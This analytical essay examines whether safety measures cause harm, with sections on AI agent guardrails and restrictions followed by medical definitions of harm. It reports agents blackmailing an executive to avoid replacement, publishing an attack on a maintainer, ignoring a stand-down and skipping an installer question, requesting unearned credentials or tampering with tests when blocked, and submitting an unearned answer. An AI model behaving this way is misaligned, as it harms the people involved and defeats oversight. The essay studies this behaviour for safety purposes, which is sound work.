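In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change for a guardrail that can block actions. Before each tool call runs, a second language model checks it for wrong details, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. It can send the call back for correction, and after two failed corrections it blocks the call and alerts a person. Naik and colleagues tested the guardrail on 580 simulated tasks, such as arranging meetings and looking up orders, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent.

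| | Correct with the guardrail | Wrong with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | 427 | 2 |
| Wrong without it | 30 | 121 |

The guardrail corrected 30 of 151 failures and turned 2 of 429 successes into failures, which lowered the failure rate from 26.0% to 21.2%. These failures are wrong answers and wrong sequences of tool calls, many of which would be harmless. The results show that the guardrail seldom disrupts correct work, but they are weaker evidence about whether it prevents or causes unsafe actions.

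Two spoiled runs is surprisingly few if the guarded runs were fresh attempts. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one of the better agents, running without a guardrail, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt but only 49.1% on all five attempts. Results on the tasks in *Guardian Agent Bench* may vary less, but Naik and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show this. Seven of the paper's eight authors work for Vectara, which sells a platform for building agents.

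A count of zero needs similar care. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans 31 times after a guardrail gave them safety feedback, and never replaced one unsafe tool call with another. But if agents did this in 9% of revisions, a sample of 31 would still contain no cases about one time in 20.

### Advice and binding checks

AgentGuard only advises the agent, while the guardrail that Naik and colleagues tested can overrule it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Their guardrail uses a language model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In the advisory version, the agent can ask for a prediction and is free to ignore it. In the binding version, the guardrail checks each eligible action and sends risky ones back for revision.

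The table gives the results for digital office work. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, data and information sharing.

| Model | Safety score without the guardrail | Change with advice | Change with binding checks | Change in task completion with binding checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | −3.41 | +8.29 | −1.22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | −1.87 | +10.09 | −8.43 |
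| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | +0.61 | +2.69 | +0.09 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | +2.61 | +5.78 | −4.66 |

Binding checks raised the safety score of all four models, but advice lowered it for two. These results suggest that whether advice improves or reduces safety depends on the model, though Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't report repeating any of these comparisons to measure chance variation.

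They tested Qwen without a guardrail three times, as the baseline for three different predictors, and its safety scores were 76.81, 78.79 and 77.40. Scores can evidently differ by up to 2 points without a guardrail, so the advisory results for GLM and Gemini could easily be chance. The one for GPT is not much larger. The result for Qwen is harder to dismiss as chance, because advice lowered its score with all three predictors, by 3.4, 5.9 and 4.8 points.

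Advice could increase the probability of harm by falsely reassuring an agent. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it. The predictor found no violations, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. The reassurance contributed to harm only if the prediction was wrong and the agent would otherwise have checked further. The transcript can't show whether the agent would have done so, since it had already prepared the report when it asked.

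Zhao and colleagues also tested the guardrail on simulated household tasks, measuring the share of tasks that the agent completed while passing every safety check. With binding checks, this share rose by 12.6 points for Gemini and fell by 0.6 for Qwen, 1.5 for GPT and 7.1 for GLM. In the advisory version, GPT never asked for a prediction, yet its share fell from 27.5% to 22.0%, either by chance or because the mere presence of the prediction tool changed its behaviour. This 5.5-point fall again gives a measure of the noise, and of the four changes with binding checks, only Gemini's is much larger.

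There is earlier, weaker evidence that safety advice can backfire. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) reports that telling seven chatbots to verify claims before repeating them made six of them repeat more false claims. But the tests used chat prompts instead of agents, and the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the model that did worst.

### Attempted and completed violations

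A guardrail can score well on safety simply because the agent gets almost nothing done and so has few chances to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions in the binding version, so that the guardrail cleared actions it had predicted to be risky and blocked those it had predicted to be safe. Gemini's safety score rose to 100, and its task completion score fell to 4.7.

Researchers also have to choose whether to count the violations an agent attempts or only those it completes. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank whose rules forbid transfers of more than $1,000 and forbid splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. One version of the bank blocks forbidden transfers and records them as attempts, while the other lets them through and records them as completed violations. When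 the request involved some arithmetic, an agent using Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases at the blocking bank and completed one in 41% of cases at the permissive bank.

Yu and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions doesn't follow from their figures, which come from different runs. At the blocking bank, enforcement stopped every attempt it caught, and the permissive bank had no enforcement. We would need the attempt rate at the permissive bank, which they don't report. If it was also 82%, half of those attempts failed for reasons other than enforcement, and blocking had no effect on how often the agent tried. If it was 41%, attempts were twice as common at the blocking bank, perhaps because blocked agents tried something else.

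The difference might not come from the blocking at all. In one example, an agent that had to transfer $2,000 first sent $1,000 at the permissive bank, but first tried to send the full $2,000 at the blocking bank. The two runs diverged before either bank responded, although Yu and colleagues had set the temperature to zero to make the outputs repeatable. They also give the number of cases inconsistently, as 50 in one place and 100 in another.

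Which outcome to count depends on the decision. If a bank is deciding whether to switch on a block that never misses, it needs to count only completed violations, which the block would cut from 41% to zero. If the block sometimes misses, or the bank may later remove it, the bank also needs to count attempts. Suppose the agent makes one forbidden attempt in 82% of cases and the block catches 95% of those attempts, so about 4% of cases end in a violation. A test that counted only completed violations would make this agent look as safe as one that attempts a violation in 4% of cases and has no block.

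## When a block or a shutdown notice leads an AI agent to do harm

Yu and colleagues' figures couldn't show whether blocked agents at the simulated bank tried something else. An agent that can't make a payment might give up, ask for help or look for another way to make it, and the other way is sometimes worse than the action the block prevented.

In the sufficient-cause model, the block would then be one component of the harm. A plausible full set has four components:

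- A restriction stops the agent's normal way of doing the task. It could be a denied permission, a person's refusal or a notice that somebody will shut the agent down.
- Training or instructions push the agent strongly towards finishing.
- A harmful alternative is within its reach.
- It has no accepted way to stop.

This would be escalation, as in the Iberian blackout, because activating the restriction makes further harm more likely. If the four components are right, removing any one of them prevents harm by this route, and three of them can be removed without changing the restriction. The proposal also makes the testable predictions that unsafe behaviour will be more common with a restriction than without one, and that it will become rarer when agents get an accepted way to stop.

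### Repair tasks that an agent can't finish

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested both predictions with a benchmark called ImpasseBench, which puts faults into the computer environment for 102 software repair tasks. Six kinds of fault were "persistent barriers", which only outside help could remove. For example, the file that needed repair might be read-only. Eight models attempted the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

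Chen and colleagues used fixed rules to mark the step at which an agent had seen enough to know it was stuck. For a locked file, the agent had to have its edit refused and then either find out who owned the file or fail to change the permissions. They also counted unsafe requests, meaning attempts to get credentials the agent hadn't been given or to tamper with the tests that check its work. A request counted even if the system refused it.

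| Runs without the handoff tool described below | Runs | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 816 | 0 |
| Temporary fault that clears on retry | 1,632 | 0 |
| Fault that prevents testing but not repair | 2,080 | 1 |
| Persistent barrier | 4,344 | 166 (3.8%) |

The first prediction holds. Chen and colleagues chose where to put the barriers and ran the same tasks with and without them, so neither the agents' choices nor the difficulty of the tasks can explain the difference. The true rate without barriers may not be exactly zero, since a rate of 0.1% could easily produce no cases in 816 runs. But it is low enough that the barriers must account for nearly all of the 3.8%.

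Every unsafe request under a persistent barrier came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. Agents reached that point after 7.5 steps on average and then made about 39 more tool calls, so most opportunities for an unsafe request came after it. But if unsafe requests had been spread evenly over each run, about 25 of the 166 runs would have had one before that point. The agents seem to have turned to unsafe methods after ordinary ones failed.

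### Giving the agent a way to stop

To test the second prediction, Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with an extra tool that hands the task to a human, and instructed the agents to use it for problems they couldn't fix themselves. Calling the tool ends the run and files a report on what is wrong and what help the agent needs.

In 4,271 pairs of runs, the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck in both the run with the tool and the run without it. Unsafe requests followed in 166 of the runs without the tool (3.89%) and 29 of those with it (0.68%), a fall of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 3.8).

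The test for joint causes is also positive when the two factors are the barrier and the lack of a handoff tool. The rate of unsafe requests is 3.8% with both, 0.7% with only the barrier and zero with only the missing tool, so the rate with both is 3.1 percentage points higher than the other two combined. On at least some tasks, then, the two factors together made an unsafe request more likely than the sum of their separate risks.

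Part of the fall may have come from shorter runs. Agents with the tool made 17.5 calls on average after they had enough evidence, compared with 38.9 without it. If every later call carried the same risk, shorter runs alone would have cut the rate from 3.89% to about 1.75%. They could explain even more of the fall if unsafe requests tend to come late. In one run without the tool, an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence at step 13 and made its first unsafe request at step 69. In the matching run with the tool, it handed the task over at step 43. Operators benefit either way, but the result doesn't prove that agents choose more safely at any given step.

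The fourth component also needs rewording. Even without the new handoff tool, agents already had an accepted way to stop, because they could end a run by honestly reporting that they hadn't been able to verify their work. Agents also made unsafe requests in 29 runs where the handoff tool was available. The important factor seems to be whether the agent has a way to stop that it will use.

### Differences between models

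The pooled rate hides large differences between the eight models. Of the 166 runs with unsafe requests, 98 came from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Model | Persistent-barrier runs with an unsafe request, no tool | Change with the tool, in points | Calls after enough evidence, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.05% | −13.63 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.24% | −4.24 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.05% | −4.05 | 11.1 |
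| Kimi K2.5 | 3.31% | −3.31 | 67.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55% | +0.37 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.37% | −0.37 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0% | 0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0% | 0 | 14.6 |

Persistence can't fully explain the unsafe requests, although Chen and colleagues argue that it drives them. Haiku made 66 further calls per run and almost never tried anything unsafe, while Sol made 11 and tried something unsafe in 4% of runs. Relative to the number of calls, Sol's rate was about as high as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. A persistent agent has more chances to do something unsafe, but whether it takes them depends on something else about the model, such as its training.

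The handoff tool is also a protective measure, so it too could cause harm. Across all the faults, unsafe requests appeared only without the tool in 154 pairs of runs, only with it in 17, and in both runs in 13. Some of those 17 would occur by chance, because each pair has only one run with the tool and one without. Haiku's increase, from three runs to five, is also too small to mean much.

The tool did clearer harm on one of the temporary faults. In ten of 816 runs, the agent handed over the task with nothing repaired, although the fault cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were Terra's, and Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The overall success rate on these faults for all eight models changed little.

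A handoff also takes someone's time. Chen and colleagues had Terra, one of the models in the experiment, judge 3,149 of the reports without seeing which model wrote them. It rated 74.1% as sufficient for a person to act on. Most of the rest did not clearly explain what the agent had already done.

Some models rarely use a reporting tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a report in only 19.7% of its runs with a persistent barrier. On a separate set of tasks, giving it reminders of the evidence it had collected and a partly completed report raised its handoff rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. This helped it finish more tasks once the barrier was gone, but it couldn't reduce unsafe requests, because Qwen had made none to begin with.

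### From faults to guardrails

The barriers in ImpasseBench were faults, not safety measures, so applying the results to guardrails is an inference. It is reasonable for restrictions that look like faults to the agent, since a locked file gives the same error whether an administrator locked it deliberately or by mistake. It is weaker when a guardrail returns a reason for the block or suggests a permitted alternative.

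A fault also has no benefit to offset the harm. ImpasseBench therefore provides evidence about A in the earlier formula, the route to harm that includes the measure, but not about B, the danger that the measure removes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly and persistently blocks legitimate work in 5% of runs, and 3.8% of those runs then include an unsafe request. The guardrail adds about 2 such runs per 1,000. If it prevents unsafe actions of similar seriousness in 20 runs per 1,000, it is still well worth having. With a model like Gemini 3.5 Flash, the guardrail would add about 9 such runs per 1,000, and the margin would be much smaller.

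### Threats of replacement and conflicts of goals

A notice that an agent will be replaced is a different kind of restriction, because it threatens to end all the agent's work. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent reads in company emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an extramarital affair, which the agent could use for blackmail.

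Anthropic varied two factors: whether the agent faced replacement, and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal it had given the agent.

| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of goals | Almost no blackmail | Less blackmail for most models, but nearly as much for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Conflict of goals | Anthropic measured leaks of confidential documents instead | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, DeepSeek-R1 79% |

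Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in nearly every run with both the conflict and the threat, and almost never with neither. It is harder to say whether the two factors have to act together. The joint-action test subtracts the rate of blackmail with each factor alone, but the experiment on conflict alone measured a different harm, so its rates can't be used. For Claude Opus 4, the test would be positive only if the two single-factor rates added up to less than 96%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the threat alone produced almost as much blackmail as both factors, so the subtraction would leave at most a few percentage points.

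The experiment can't test the fourth component either, because Anthropic deliberately gave the agents no harmless way to achieve their goals in any of the main runs. The 96% result applies to agents in this position and is not an estimate of how often agents in ordinary offices would blackmail anyone.

Critics point out that the scenarios are artificial. The affair, the replacement and the deadline all appear in a handful of emails, which makes blackmail look like the natural next step. Anthropic acknowledged this problem, but also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that the model's behaviour in tests may understate the risk. But those beliefs were not randomly assigned, and the reasoning that led the model to call the situation real might also have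 made blackmail more likely.

Newer models do much better on these tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports almost no such behaviour. But the model recognised many scenarios as tests, and when researchers suppressed its internal signals of that recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. The near-zero rate may therefore reflect safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

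### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. In his first post, reprinted in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh links the incident to Anthropic's experiments. He notes that Anthropic had called its scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, and argues that the threat is no longer theoretical. The cases aren't quite alike, since this agent published its attack at once instead of threatening to.

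The restriction in this case was matplotlib's rule that a human must take responsibility for any new code. The rule protects volunteers from a flood of poor AI-written contributions. Mossdorf writes in *WTF* that Shambaugh's closing comment explained that the task was meant for human contributors. The agent apologised in a second article a day later.

The other three components seem to have been present too. The agent's anonymous operator later shared the file that defined its personality, which Shambaugh reproduces in a later post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when right. The harmful alternative was posting on a blog, where the operator had told the agent to write often about its work. When the agent reported comments on its contributions, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond,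 dont ask me".

Without the refusal, this article would almost certainly not have existed, because the refusal was its subject. But the maintainers would have turned the code down anyway, because according to Shambaugh they later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making. The useful comparison is therefore between refusing the code because the contributor was an AI and refusing it on technical grounds. The article was a bitter complaint about the first. A technical refusal might have led to a revised contribution or a different angry article, and the record doesn't show which would have happened.

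The agent may not have acted on its own. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of continuous activity and articles that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an agent of this kind might well do this unprompted, but added that an operator could easily have told it to. If the operator did, the refusal was still part of the cause, but it led a person to do harm using the agent.

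The source of the personality file is uncertain as well. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down appeared. In an interview in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said he didn't think the agent had gone far outside the role the file described. That makes the file a plausible component cause, but nobody has tested this by running the same agent with a different file and having the same person refuse its code.

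We can't tell from a single attack how often AI agents retaliate when their contributions are refused. We would also need to know how many of their contributions maintainers have closed without retaliation. This agent went on submitting code to other projects, and Shambaugh reports no other attacks. If any of those projects also rejected its code, then a refusal and this personality file weren't enough on their own to cause an attack.

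### The agent that ignored a stand-down

The other field case comes from a university laboratory where six AI agents helped with research. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs it from system logs. The main agent had recommended installing a software tool immediately. An oversight agent objected, and the lead researcher agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

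Six hours later, the researcher sent the main agent an article about the same tool and asked for its thoughts. During the conversation he wrote "continué", meaning that it should keep talking. The agent treated this as approval and started to install the tool:

1. The first installation stopped because it needed a person to answer a question.
2. The agent repeated it in a way that skipped the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's existing skills.
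3. It installed a package for the whole system.
4. It tried to set up access to an outside service, which failed.
5. It tried to install more software with administrator rights, and the system refused.

The researcher stopped the agent twelve minutes after the conversation began. The oversight agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day, but nobody discovered the 107 components or the damaged list until a fuller investigation days later.

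Cuadros and Maiga describe each step as a response to the failure of the one before. Their table of results supports this for only two of the four transitions, from step 1 to step 2 and from step 4 to step 5. Steps 2 and 3 both succeeded, so the agent also took on wider privileges when nothing had blocked it. This weakens the idea that failed operations drove the whole sequence.

Each of the three restrictions has to be judged by what would have happened without it. The stand-down order probably didn't cause the installation, because the agent had recommended the tool before being told not to install it. Without the order, the researcher might have approved the installation, or the agent might have gone ahead anyway. The question that stopped step 1 is more likely to have been a cause. Without it, the agent would have had nothing to skip, although the first installation might have done the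 same damage. The refusal of administrator rights looks plainly protective, because it stopped the agent from going further.

The case also raises a doubt about the fourth component. The agent had guidelines to ask first if it was uncertain, and the researcher was in the conversation, so it had an accepted way to stop. It also had guidelines to be resourceful before asking, and nothing in the system gave either instruction priority. As in the 29 ImpasseBench runs, the agent did harm even though it had the option to stop.

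Cuadros and Maiga suspect that the article's enthusiastic description of the tool helped trigger the installation, but they say they can't tell from one case what would have happened with a different article. They also say that the agent's later explanation of its own behaviour may not reveal the real mechanism. The logs contain nothing comparable from about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access. That suggests something unusual happened that day, but the article, the earlier stand-down and the ambiguous "continué" all occurred within a few hours, so their effects can't be separated using the logs.

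### When blocks and failures go together

To go beyond single cases, researchers can collect many logs and check whether runs that hit a block end badly more often. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports data of this kind from real security restrictions, covering 12 combinations of model and supporting software on 89 computing tasks. Under the strictest rules, agents had limited network access, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. The study measured harm as failure to complete the task, which is much less serious than an unsafe request.

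The restrictions themselves caused failures. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest rules, the success rate fell from 72.5% with no restrictions to 65.1%. Both conditions used the same tasks, so the difference is a fair estimate of the average effect.

Failures in individual runs are harder to attribute to the blocks. For 32 of the tasks, the benchmark's original solution no longer worked under the strict rules, although another solution did. On these tasks, agents succeeded in 66.2% of runs without a block and 46.7% of runs with at least one. Davidovich and colleagues warn against reading this gap as an effect of the blocks, because harder tasks lead to both more blocks and more failures.

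An invented example shows how a gap like this can arise when blocks do no harm at all.

| | Runs | Runs that hit a block | Success rate, blocked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Harder tasks | 100 | 60 | 40% |

Of the 70 blocked runs, 33 (47%) succeed, compared with 97 (75%) of the 130 others, although hitting a block doesn't change the outcome of any run. Concluding that blocks lower the success rate would be the same error as blaming a safety measure for accidents at the dangerous sites where managers installed it.

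In the real data, comparing similar tasks doesn't show whether blocks cause failures. On tasks where the original solution still worked, agents succeeded in 80.5% of unblocked runs and 59.1% of blocked ones. Blocks occurred in 14.4% of runs, so if they caused the whole gap, the restrictions would have lowered the success rate on these tasks by about 3 points. The rate actually fell by 2 points, which could be due to chance, so blocks may have caused most of the gap or none of it. Successful runs on these tasks also had slightly more blocked actions on average than failed ones, which is hard to reconcile with a simple model in which each block makes failure more likely.

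Looking for a way round a block isn't necessarily unsafe either. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs on two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from agents reaching the result another way, such as by compiling a tool they couldn't download. Most of these workarounds would count as legitimate repair work in ImpasseBench's terms.

One task produced a more troubling response. It required an agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, the units of text a model processes, but the strict rules blocked the download. In 13 runs, the agent passed by submitting the expected number. Davidovich and colleagues examined one of these runs and found no successful download or count, so the model may have memorised the answer. The block may have led the agent to present work it hadn't done, but an agent that already knew the number might have skipped the work even with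 full access. To test whether the block made a difference, researchers could save the run just before the download and restart it many times with and without the block.

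## Deciding whether to keep, restrict or change the measure

If tests like these show that a measure sometimes causes harm, its owner has five choices: keep it for everyone, restrict it to people without the partner condition, remove the partner condition, redesign the measure, or withdraw it. To compare them, we can use the earlier crossover example and assume that 40% of people have the condition. In that example, the measure cut the risk from 10% to 2% in people without the condition and raised it from 12% to 30% in people with it.

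| Choice | Overall risk | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure for everyone | 13.2% | The condition is rare |
| Restrict it to people without the condition | 6.0% with a perfect test, 7.2% with one that is right 90% of the time | A good, affordable test exists |
| Remove the condition | 2.0% if this works for everyone | The condition helps to cause the harm, and somebody can change it |
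| Redesign the measure | 7.2% for the redesign described below | Engineers can weaken the harmful route without losing most of the protection |
| Withdraw the measure | 10.8% | The condition is common and none of the other choices is practical |

If the only options are to keep or withdraw the measure, the owner should withdraw it. Among 10,000 people, withdrawal would prevent 720 harms in those with the condition and allow 480 more in everyone else. Using a perfect test to restrict the measure to people without the condition would prevent the 720 harms without allowing the 480. Regulators were aiming for this when they required proof of earlier infection before vaccination with Dengvaxia.

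Removing the condition can do better still, because people who had it can then benefit from the measure. Even if removal succeeds for only 64% of people with the condition, the overall risk is 6%, the same as with perfect screening. But if the condition is only a marker for the real cause, removing it will change nothing.

A redesign may give up some protection to avoid the harm, as weaker air bags did. Suppose a new version has no effect on people with the condition, so their risk stays at 12%, and leaves everyone else with a risk of 4% instead of 2%. The overall risk is 7.2%, as low as with the imperfect test, but nobody needs testing. But the new version is a new measure and may have its own partner conditions.

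### How good the test has to be

This table shows what happens to 10,000 people if the test is right 90% of the time in both groups.

| | Test says the condition is absent, so they get the measure | Test says it is present, so they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Condition absent | 5,400 people, 108 harms | 600 people, 60 harms |
| Condition present | 400 people, 120 harms | 3,600 people, 432 harms |

The total is 720 harms, compared with 600 for a perfect test. Each percentage point of accuracy lost adds 12 harms. A test that is right 60% of the time leads to 1,080 harms, the same as withdrawing the measure and testing nobody.

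Missing the condition is the worse error, because giving the measure to somebody who has the condition adds 18 points to their risk, while withholding it from somebody who doesn't adds 8. If the test gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the owner should give the measure to anyone whose chance of having the condition is below 31%, the break-even prevalence calculated earlier.

The same threshold explains why an accurate test can be useless. If 3% of people have the condition, only 22% of those who test positive have it. People who test positive are still better off, on average, with the measure, so the owner should give it to everyone. If more than 80% of people have the condition, so many of those who test negative also have it that the owner should withdraw the measure. Using the 90% test to decide who gets the measure gives the lowest risk when prevalence is between about 5% and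 80%.

The cost of testing narrows this range. Suppose a test costs $20 per person. At a prevalence of 40%, testing 10,000 people prevents 360 harms compared with withdrawing the measure, at about $560 each. At 5%, it prevents only 5 harms compared with keeping the measure for everyone, at $40,000 each. A perfect test costing $200 per person would prevent another 120 harms at a prevalence of 40%, at $15,000 for each additional harm prevented. Whether that is worth paying depends on how severe the harm is, which could be anything from a rash to death.

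### Is causing harm worse than failing to prevent it?

These calculations give every harm the same weight. But many people think that killing a patient with a treatment is worse than failing to save one. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example in which the average can't reflect this preference.

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients recover, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the mild one. The table sorts 100 patients by response type, on the assumption that the harsh drug is equally likely to kill those who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died.

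| Response type | Mild drug | Harsh drug |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 0 | 10 |
| Saved | 30 | 40 |
| Doomed | 20 | 10 |
| Immune | 50 | 40 |
| Deaths if all are treated | 20 | 20 |
| Deaths if none is treated | 50 | 50 |

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, here no treatment. Utility is a number for how well off the patient is. They define:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

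If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the average harm is the share of patients harmed, which is 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the harsh one. Benefit is defined in the opposite way, and it can be proved that average benefit minus average harm equals the gain in average utility. A decision-maker who looks only at average utility will therefore accept causing one more death for each extra death prevented.

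To avoid this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 2, an action has to prevent three deaths to make up for each one it causes. The mild drug scores 0.8 for any λ, while the harsh drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

Penalising harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variation in returns never makes this trade, and may cancel the investment to avoid losses that the market, not the assistant, would have caused. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

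Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the model, a somewhat lower dose could cut the harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average improvement. The harm figures depend on the model's assumptions about how individual patients differ.

### What decision rules can miss

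Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another action would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. They prove that a rule with their penalty never chooses such an action. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any rule that scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome will choose a strictly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if engineers retrain the system afterwards.

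The two drugs show why. Engineers could teach a system to prefer the mild drug by penalizing deaths after the harsh one. Suppose the drugs then swapped mechanisms, so that the formerly mild one now cured 80% and killed 20%. The recovery rates would stay the same, and the system would keep choosing a drug that now kills people who would have lived without it.

The theorem shows that such a change exists but gives no reason to think it is likely. The remedy also needs a causal model, which Richens and colleagues assume is available. Someone who knew only the recovery rates couldn't discover the swap or update the penalty.

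### An alternative definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. If the default is the treatment clinical guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows the guidelines can never cause harm, even if the patient has a severe allergic reaction. Instead, they use a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. By their definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes that outcome rather than a better one.

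They apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, has too little time to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, injuring him much less than a collision would have. If the default action is to do nothing, steering into the fence caused no harm. If the default utility is that of an uninjured driver, steering into it did harm Bob, but not "strictly", because doing nothing would have been worse. If Bob is right that he would have escaped unhurt had the car alerted him, steering into the fence did strictly harm him.

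Under this definition, an engineer can say that a measure injured somebody without implying that the person would have been safer without it. The definition also changes the figures for the two drugs. *Quantifying Harm*, also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, puts the harm at 16% of patients for the mild drug and 20% for the harsh one. The 16% equals four fifths of the mild drug's deaths, which suggests that they count a death as harm if the harsh drug would have prevented it. The 20% is everybody the harsh drug kills, including patients the disease would have killed anyway.

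The choice of default can change which option is less harmful. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery gives him a 90% chance of full health (utility 1) and a 10% chance of death (utility 0). If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medicine and 0.1 for surgery. If the default is his present condition, the expected harm is 0 for the medicine and 0.05 for surgery.

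Beckers and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty when harm falls disproportionately on an identifiable group. A measure with a partner condition can easily concentrate harm in this way. When 20% of people have the condition, the crossover measure lowers the overall risk but exposes those people to a 30% risk.

### The case against counting individual harms

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call decisions based on individual harm "dangerously misguided". Their example is the trial in which 49% of patients recovered with treatment and 21% without it. Treating everyone gives 49% recovery, and no other rule can do better without more information about the patients. The treatment might harm up to 21% of patients, but nobody can observe which ones, before or after treatment. Dawid and Senn see no ethical justification for a rule that leads to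 fewer recoveries.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that giving extra weight to individual harm generally means that more people die. Suppose chemists improve the harsh drug so that it cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. It now harms about 5%, so with λ = 3 it scores 0.9 − 0.15, or 0.75. The mild drug scores 0.8, so doctors following the rule would still choose it, although 20 in 100 patients would die instead of 10.

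Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that nobody can check such a policy by looking at its results, because nobody can tell which response type each person who died belonged to. Under the alternative they describe, a treatment harms a patient if it worsens the expected outcome for people with the same known characteristics. By this definition, giving Dengvaxia to a child known never to have had dengue is harm, but fitting an air bag that kills an adult is not if nobody could have told him apart from the adults it saves. They don't endorse either approach, but they think policymakers should know what each one commits them to.

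For the crossover measure, suppose again that 20% of people have the condition and that no test for it exists. The four risks then limit the share of people the measure harms to between 3.6% and 7.6%, and the share it saves is always 2.8 percentage points higher. Somebody who thinks causing a harm is 1.3 times as bad as failing to prevent one should keep the measure wherever the true share lies in that range, and somebody who thinks it is twice as bad should withdraw it. At 1.5 times, the right choice depends on the true share, which the trial can't show.

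### Replies to the critics

The newest reply, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), addresses whether such preferences make sense at all. It responds to Gelman and Mikhaeil's Russian roulette example, in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. If a life saved by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other, and the two guns' outcomes are independent, the rule recommends the gun that is more likely to kill.

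Koch and colleagues accept the arithmetic but apply the same numbers to a court. About 86% of arrested people avoid another arrest if the judge sets cash bail, and 83% do if the judge releases them. If each person's outcome under bail is independent of their outcome under release, bail prevents an arrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks harm caused by state coercion is worse than harm the state fails to prevent could reasonably choose release, so whether the weights are absurd depends on the decision they are used for.

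They also prove that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if the preferences apply to complete sets of potential outcomes and not only to what actually happens. The circular rankings that Sawant and Stensrud warned about can appear when a treatment's value depends on which alternatives are available.

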